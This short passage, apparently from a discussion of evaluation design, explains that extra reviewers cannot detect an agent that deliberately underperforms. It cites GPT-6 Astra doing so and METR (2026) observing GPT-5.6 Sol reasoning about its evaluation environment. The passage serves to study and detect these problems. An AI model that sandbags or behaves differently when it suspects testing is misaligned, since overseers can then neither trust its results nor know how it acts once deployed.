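Adding reviewers wouldn't help detect an agent that deliberately underperforms, as GPT-6 Astra did, because the reviewers would be right to fail its work. Detecting deliberate underperformance requires matched tasks, which this design doesn't include. An agent may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. METR (2026) observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and even careful grading can't show what such a model would do outside that environment.
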